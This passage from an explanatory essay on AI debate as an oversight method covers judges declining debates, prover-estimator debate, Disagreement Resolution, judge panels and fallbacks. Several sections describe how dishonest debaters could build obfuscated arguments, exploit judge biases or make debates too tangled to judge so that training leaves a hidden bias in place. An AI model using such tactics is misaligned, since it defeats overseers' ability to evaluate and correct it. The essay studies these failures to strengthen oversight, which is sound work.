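They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater shows with a reliable test that it does. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that there is no factor below X and none above X, so there is none at all. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always say which one could find the factors by repeatedly narrowing the range, and RSA-2048 was chosen to make that impractical.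 The dishonest debater can also claim that some step in the proof of the test must be wrong, without saying which.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge, because the honest side could explain that checking a proof is much easier than factoring the number. They found more realistic cases harder, and for every physics question they studied, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string, they could build a dishonest argument that looked like an honest one.

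The dishonest debater asserts a smaller claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It uses the claim to support its answer, then repeats this with another claim. After ten such claims, the chance that all of them are true is about one in a thousand, so at least one is almost certainly false, but the debater does not know which.

Checking a few steps of a long argument is unlikely to catch a single mistake. If one of an argument's 100 steps is false, a judge who checks five at random finds it 5% of the time. If 30 are false, the judge finds at least one 84% of the time. Debate can therefore still expose long arguments that contain many mistakes and short arguments that the judge can check completely, but it may not expose a long argument that a single mistake ruins.

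Honest arguments can have this shape too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments, and each had about 30 steps before it was half finished. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side. In both kinds of debate, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who says it is probably sound, and another who says there must be a mistake somewhere.

A judge that declines all such debates avoids approving the false arguments, which is why Anthropic's plan allowed debates to go undecided, but it also turns away the true ones. A dishonest debater who can write an obfuscated argument about any physics question can get any physics debate declined, earning half a point each time if that is the score for a declined debate. Thirteenth-century families who sent a widow to accuse a killer also gained by avoiding trial by battle, but her being a woman did not make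 the facts harder to judge.

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. Their debaters argued about stories roughly 28,000 characters long, and a single quotation could expose a lie. They also let the judge ask questions, which Barnes and Christiano did not. Their result is encouraging for disputes that a document can settle, but it is weak evidence about long chains of reasoning in physics or mathematics.

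### Prover-estimator debate

One way to deal with the problem is to stop requiring the honest debater to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2024 rules already let an honest debater win with modest computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, while a person checks only a fixed number of steps. But the honest debater must be able to write out its reasoning in steps careful people could check. A model that reaches an answer from long experience, as a doctor may recognise a disease at a glance, might not be able to do that.

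In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, which gives the two debaters different jobs. As UK AISI describes it, the prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and the estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice can then dispute an estimate, and the debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches one a person can judge.

Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives every step a 99% chance of being true. If the judge treats the steps as independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so Alice has not proved her conclusion. To beat Bob, she has to show that his estimates are wrong. But a step she picks at random will be true 99 times in 100, as he estimated, so Alice, rather than Bob, now needs to know which step is false.

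This works only if the reward for estimates is right. Barnes and Christiano point out that if the honest estimate is 98% and a rival says 99.99%, the rival's number looks better 98% of the time. A debater rewarded for winning would learn to exaggerate. Under the logarithmic score from the student debates, the honest estimate averages −0.14 and the exaggerated one −0.27, because the exaggerated estimate is penalized so heavily in the other 2% of cases.

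An honest Alice may suffer as well. If all 100 steps are true and Bob still gives each a 99% chance of being true, the judge again arrives at 37%. Bob's estimates are only slightly off, so proving him wrong would take a very large number of checks. The method therefore relies on a stability assumption that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not change the conclusion much.

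Some arguments meet this condition easily. If a conclusion rests on ten independent measurements and needs at least six of them to be correct, Bob can lower his estimate for each to 90% and the conclusion is still 99.8% likely. A proof fails the condition if every line depends on the one before. Alice then has to find a sturdier argument for the same answer. If there isn't one, she may fail to prove something true. In effect, prover-estimator debate counts an undecided claim as unproved. The judge has less need to decline because Bob's estimates already include the doubt.

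The mathematics also requires that Bob not need vastly more computation than Alice. UK AISI limits the difference to a polynomial factor, which could still be large in practice. Proving that a good strategy exists does not show that training will find it. UK AISI says there is significant uncertainty about whether ordinary training methods would find one in a realistic time, partly because models may struggle to turn knowledge they learned as rules of thumb into step-by-step arguments.

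### Training without the hardest cases

When a judge declines during training, the debaters may learn nothing from the debate. Many training methods have a model try the same question several times and then make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If the judge declines every attempt at a question, they all get the same score, whether that is zero or half a point, and the model does not change.

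When a judge declines some attempts, the reward for those attempts affects what the debater learns. Suppose an honest debater makes eight attempts, wins one, loses one and has six declined. If a win scores one point and losses and declined attempts score zero, the average is one eighth of a point, and training discourages each declined attempt as much as the loss. Some of the declined attempts may have been excellent arguments that this judge could not follow. The debater learns to argue at the judge's level, which is useful when a simpler argument exists but is likely to teach it to oversimplify when none does.

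Leaving out the six attempts avoids punishing good arguments, but it also spares debaters who confuse the judge on purpose. Training makes clear losses less common but doesn't discourage muddled debates, so these gradually make up a larger share of the dishonest side's debates.

Declining also changes what the model practises on. If 40 of 100 questions are hard and the judge declines 30 debates, all of them on hard questions, then only 10 of the 70 debates that produce a reward are about hard questions, and their share drops from 40% to 14%. The developer wanted debate for the hard questions, but may end up with a model that is honest about easy ones and almost untrained on hard ones. A forced verdict gives some information about hard questions if the judge is right more often than not. If the judge is wrong more often than right, it is better to give no reward than a misleading one, particularly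 as debaters can learn to exploit the judge's errors.

The judge can miss practice in the same way. Anthropic trained its judge alongside the debaters, using the true answers, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same questions but given no arguments, stayed at about 67%. The improvement presumably came from learning to read arguments. A judge trained only on the debates it didn't decline would get no better at the others.

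A model might also get the judge to decline debates so that training doesn't change the model's behaviour. UK AISI worries about a similar tactic, exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies because training would reward them and so change the model. If a model gave biased advice about one subject, it could make every debate on that subject too tangled to judge, and training would leave the bias in place. UK AISI's plan depends on using debate to evaluate every answer, even after the system is in use, to keep the share of wrong answers below a limit. The limit would not cover answers that the judge declined to assess.

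The developer could recover part of the missing reward by sampling. Suppose the judge declines 30 debates and the developer can have the fallback decide only three. If the developer picks the three at random and counts each result ten times, the debaters' expected reward is the same as if the fallback had decided all 30. The reward is noisier, but no debater can count on escaping judgment by confusing the judge. The developer would also find out what kinds of debate the judge had been declining.

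## What could decide the case when the judge declines

When English courts excused an accuser from battle, a jury decided the case. A developer whose AI judge declines a debate can choose among several procedures, which differ in accuracy, cost and how easily a dishonest model could abuse them.

Two of the options take little work. If the judge was fairly accurate before it read the arguments, as Gemma-3-4B was in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, that first answer can decide the case. If software can test the answer, for instance by running the median program on a thousand lists, nobody has to understand the debate. The case is harder to decide when the judge knew little beforehand and software can't test the answer.

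### Disagreement Resolution

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the two strong models stop defending fixed positions and work out together which of them is right. They borrowed the idea from human mediation, in which a mediator helps two sides reach agreement instead of deciding the dispute for them. The procedure has five steps.

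1. Each model answers the question separately and gives its reasons.
2. If the answers differ, each model reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, meaning the disputed premise or step that the disagreement depends on.
3. Each model reconsiders how likely the two answers are. It then keeps its own answer or adopts the other one, and writes a new argument.
4. They repeat this until they agree, or for at most five turns.
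5. The judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

Suppose one model answers that the median program works and the other answers that it is faulty. The crux is what the program should do with an even number of items. The first model tests the program on such a list, finds that it returns the wrong median, and changes its answer. The judge then has one agreed answer to consider instead of two conflicting ones.

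The exchange can also leave both models wrong, if the one that was right switches to the other's answer. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. Or the two may still disagree after five turns. If both switch at the same time, they have only swapped answers.

### Why a weak judge might do better without a debate

Jiang and colleagues prove that, below some level of judging ability, Disagreement Resolution is at least as accurate as debate, provided the models' confidence is well calibrated. They consider only questions on which one of the two models starts out right. Let R be the chance that the models end up agreeing on the right answer, W the chance that they agree on the wrong one, and D the chance that they still disagree. Let q be the chance that the judge picks the right side when it has to choose. If the judge accepts whatever the models agree on, its accuracy is roughly

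R + qD

In debate the models may not change sides, so they always disagree and the judge's accuracy is just q. The proof assumes that q falls to one half as the judge's ability falls to zero. Some algebra then shows that Disagreement Resolution is better whenever

q < R / (R + W)

For example, if the models agree on the right answer 60% of the time and on the wrong one 30% of the time, a judge that picks the right side in fewer than two-thirds of debates would do better with Disagreement Resolution. A more accurate judge would do better with debate.

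The proof uses calibration to show that R is large. Let β be a model's Brier score (its average squared gap). When a model picks the wrong answer, it is off by at least one half, so its squared gap is at least a quarter. It can therefore be wrong at most 4β of the time, and the chance that at least one of the two models is wrong is at most 8β. So R is at least 1 − 8β, which guarantees that R is more than one half only if β is below 0.0625.

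The experiments could not have met this condition. The models stated their confidence as high, medium or low, which Jiang and colleagues counted as 75%, 50% and 25%. On that scale, a model that was always right and always highly confident would score exactly 0.0625. The actual scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.14 when a model settled on the right answer and from 0.41 to 0.55 when it settled on the wrong one. The evidence that the method works therefore comes from the experimental results, since the theorem shows only how it could work.

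### How it compared with debate

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions, with two pairs of models. On each question, exactly one model in the pair had started with the right answer, so a coin toss between the two answers would be right half the time. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, both far weaker than the models they judged. The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over both judges and three sets of questions.

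| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two separate arguments, no exchange | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better model's first answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of models, judge and questions, and in eight of them the difference was too large to be due to chance. Debate did no better than a coin toss. But with GPT-4o and Claude, the judges did better still when they read two separate arguments and the models did not interact. On average, a developer could have beaten Disagreement Resolution by ignoring the judge and always accepting the better model's first answer.

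That shortcut requires knowing which model is better. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on a smaller set of questions, on which each model's initial answers were right about half the time. Disagreement Resolution still beat debate in eleven of the twelve combinations, averaging 58.8% against 42.4%, so the exchange did more than hand the decision to the better model.

They also added GPT-4 as a stronger judge of GPT-4o and Claude, and ranked the three judges by how well they did alone. Compared with debate, Disagreement Resolution raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, but lowered the middle judge's by 3.7 points and the strongest judge's by 2.8. This is the pattern the theorem predicts. The evidence is thin, though. It comes from one pair of models, and on one set of questions the two small judges barely differed in ability, scoring 24.6% and 26.2%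 alone.

Jiang and colleagues describe the judge as a verifier of the agreed answer, but the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of the 607 answers that the models agreed on, and more than a third of those answers were wrong.

### What happens if a model lies

Disagreement Resolution depends on both models sincerely looking for the truth, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. They add that a dishonest model would be about as dangerous in a debate, which is hard to accept, because a debate rewards the other model for exposing a lie. Disagreement Resolution offers no such reward, and once the dishonest model has persuaded the other one, the judge hears no objection.

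It may be easy to persuade a model to change its answer. GPT-4o gave up its answer 86% of the time. On the hardest set of questions, GPT-4o and Claude reached the right answer in fewer than 40% of cases, so the model that was right gave in more often than the one that was wrong, even though nobody had told either of them to lie. Two copies of a model with the same hidden aim might not disagree in the first place.

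Training the models on the judge's verdicts would probably make this worse. Jiang and colleagues did not do this, but if the judge accepted nearly every agreed answer, the models would be rewarded for agreeing even when they were wrong. The maths experiments by Kenton and colleagues instead suggest keeping the opponent and giving a weak judge a longer debate.

In Elasky's experiments, adding a critic left 92% of gpt-oss-20B's verdicts unchanged. A developer using such a judge loses little by dropping the debate, because the critic rarely changes the verdict, but the developer still needs some other check on the models.

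The order of the procedures also matters. If Disagreement Resolution follows every declined debate, a debater with a false answer can confuse the judge and then try to persuade its opponent, with no penalty for misleading that opponent. Disagreement Resolution is safest on technical questions where the models may be mistaken but have nothing to gain by lying. Using models from different developers and having an expert check a random sample of the agreed answers would also help.

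### Panels of people

A vote among several judges could decide the case while keeping the debate and the opposing debater. If each judge is right 70% of the time and they make mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three judges and 90% with nine. But voting lowers accuracy when each judge is right less than half the time. With nine such judges, each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 27% of the time. This should concern developers because the debates that one judge declines are the ones most likely to mislead the others.

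Carro and colleagues combined people's individual answers into small panels and counted the votes, using the same questions as for single judges. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When each vote was weighted by the voter's confidence, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% afterwards, the best result of any method they tried with people.

Both gains are statistically significant, but most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. Individuals in the same data were right about 61% of the time after a debate, so a simple majority added a point or two, and weighting the votes added about four. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, still lists confidence weighting and pooling several people's ratings as open questions.

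Discussion did not help. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another version, each person discussed the debate with two language models told to argue for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

### Panels of models

None of the panel methods was significantly more accurate after the debate than before it. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8% under simple voting and from 52.5% to 55.3% under weighted voting. Panels of seven judges did no better than panels of three.

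The design made it hard for voting to succeed. Carro and colleagues told each judge to hold a true or a false belief about the topic, and gave the majority the true belief in half the panels and the false one in the rest. If every judge had voted according to its assigned belief, the majority would have been right about half the time, however many judges there were. The results therefore show that the debates changed few judges' beliefs, but they are weak evidence about panels whose judges aren't assigned their opinions.

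Making the judges discuss the case until they all agreed lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels in which most judges had the right answer gave it up during discussion. More than half the judges in the minority changed sides, compared with 5% of those in the majority. Even when they didn't have to agree, minority judges in panels of three gave up a right answer more often (25.8%) than a wrong one (17.7%).

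Mixed panels did better. Carro and colleagues drew seven judges from five different models. The debate lowered the judges' accuracy from 61.3% to 58.3%, and discussion among them then raised it to 64.3%, an overall gain of three points. The researchers also gave each judge a different personality, so the benefit may not have come from mixing the models. They did not test voting in mixed panels, which is probably what a developer would most like to know about.

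### Why nine judges can be worth two

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much the mistakes of nine models from seven families differed. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer.

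The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, φ is 0 and nine judges are worth nine votes. If all the judges fail on the same items, φ is 1 and they are worth one. Kohli found a φ of 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

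The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while we would expect independent judges to produce fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time, so a developer should not treat unanimity as near-certainty.

Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so nine models that disagree with the crowd may share a reasonable interpretation rather than a mistake. But Kohli found a similar number, 2.0, when the judges had to choose the better of two responses. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

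A panel still protects a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. Qwen3-32B was the best judge on one of Kohli's sets, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on another. A developer who has enough questions with known answers to find the best judge can use it alone and avoid paying for the others. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, at a third of the cost.

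### Could a jury stop judge hacking?

There is another argument for juries in debate besides average accuracy. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that a diverse jury might limit judge hacking. A debater that has discovered that one model favors long speeches gains less if the other jurors don't share that bias.

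Suppose a debater has 1,000 misleading arguments to choose from and each judge would fall for 200 of them. If the judges' weaknesses are unrelated, about 104 of the arguments would fool a majority of three judges and about 20 would fool a majority of nine. If the judges are copies of one model, all 200 still work. A diverse jury makes winning misleading arguments rarer, which slows down a debater that learns by trial and error, but the debater may only need to find one. Voudouris and colleagues therefore think a jury has to withstand the worst argument a debater could reach, not just a typical one. Carro and colleagues did not test this, because their debaters argued for assigned statements and did not learn from the verdicts.

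If the developer combines the judges' verdicts by averaging numerical scores, one faulty judge with an extreme score can change the result by any amount. *RoPoLL* replaces the average with a method that tolerates faults in up to half the judges, but it can't correct an error that most of them share.

### Passing the case upwards

A stronger judge is the obvious choice when the first one can't follow the argument, but it helps less when both have the same blind spots. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three stronger models judged 83 cases in which JEV, the cheap commercial judge, had been confident and wrong. The median of their verdicts matched JEV's answer in 82 of them. A few of the answers counted as correct may have been wrong, but probably not nearly all of them.

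A human expert's mistakes are more likely to differ from a model's, but experts are slow. Suppose a training run has 100,000 debates, the judge declines 30% of them, and an expert needs three hours to decide each one. That is 90,000 hours, or a year's work for about 45 people. A developer can use experts for a few important decisions but not for every reward in training.

Experts can also measure how far to trust the ordinary judge. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a UK AISI post, points out that a human judge who is wrong about only 1% of ordinary questions may be wrong far more often in debate. The debaters influence which questions reach the judge and could learn to steer every dispute toward the kinds of questions in that 1%.

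The post suggests letting Bob, who is attacking Alice's claim, overwrite a small fixed share of the judge's answers. Alice then wins only if her argument holds up whichever answers he overwrites. This resembles letting the judge decline, except that the judge loses individual answers rather than the whole debate, and Bob chooses which. A reader objected that Bob could always overwrite the few answers that matter, so Alice would lose even when she was right. The same reader asked how anyone could find the right share when most of the questions have no known answers. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time could provide some estimate, or the developer could raise the share until debate stopped producing useful work and then lower it a little.

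### When nobody is strong enough and trusted

A judge that declines a case can usefully pass it up only if someone above it can follow the debate and be trusted to report honestly. A small model may be trustworthy because its developer has tested it thoroughly. A model as capable as the debaters could follow their arguments, but the developer held the debate because nobody could check such a model's answers. Checking the stronger judge would take another debate, which would need its own judge.

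Human experts end this regress as long as they understand the subject. But Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, expect AI systems to do more and more work that people cannot assess unaided. The court in *Glanvill* had a similar problem when it could not find twelve knights who knew the truth.

Statistics offer limited help. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that a judge no more capable than the model it assesses can at most halve the number of known answers a developer needs, however the developer corrects for the judge's biases.

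A developer could still make some use of a strong judge that nobody fully trusts by letting it block an action but not approve one. A dishonest judge could then delay good work but couldn't get a harmful program into use. The downside of this arrangement depends on how much harm waiting does.

### Withholding the action

If the judge declines a debate about whether to do something, the developer can choose not to do it. The disputed program stays off the hospital's computers until someone can assess it. The developer then doesn't have to trust the debaters or a stronger judge.

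Much of the work that debate is meant to supervise can wait with little harm. Holding back one paper from the automated research system in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* would cause a delay of perhaps a few days. But using one bad paper in such a low-stakes setting would also do little damage, so withholding it gains little. And a developer that held back every result its judge could not follow would lose the difficult results it had built the system to produce.

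Sometimes doing nothing is more dangerous than acting. Imagine that hackers are exploiting a flaw in the hospital's software, and a model has written a repair that the judge can't assess. The repair has a 20% chance of being faulty, and a faulty repair would take the records offline for ten hours, so installing it now would cause two hours of downtime on average. Suppose leaving the flaw open causes an hour of downtime a day. The hospital should wait if a programmer can check the repair by tomorrow, but install it now if the check would take three days.

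Ten hours offline may be the better choice if the repair might contain a hidden way into the system, because that could do far more damage. The hospital can also look for an action that is easy to reverse, such as installing the repair on one computer or disconnecting the part of the system under attack. Before using debate for urgent decisions, a developer should work out the safe action for each kind of emergency, since "do nothing" will sometimes be the wrong default.

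### Which fallback suits which case

| Fallback | Cases it suits | Main cost | What it assumes about honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's answer from before the debate | Subjects on which tests show that the judge does well alone | Almost none | Nothing, since the debaters have not influenced it |
| An automatic test | Programs, calculations and quotations | Usually small | The debaters can't tamper with the test |
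| Disagreement Resolution | Technical questions on which the models may be mistaken but have no reason to lie | Several turns by two strong models | Both models sincerely seek the truth |
| A vote by different judges | Debates that most of the judges can follow, if their mistakes differ | One verdict from each judge | No debater has found an error that most of them share |
| A stronger model | Disputes just above the judge's level | More computation | The stronger model is itself trustworthy |
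| A human expert | A few important decisions in a field that people still understand | Hours or days for each case | The debaters can't mislead the expert |
| Withholding the action | Actions that can wait and might do serious damage | Delay, and the loss of some good work | Nothing, though a dishonest critic can use it to block good work |
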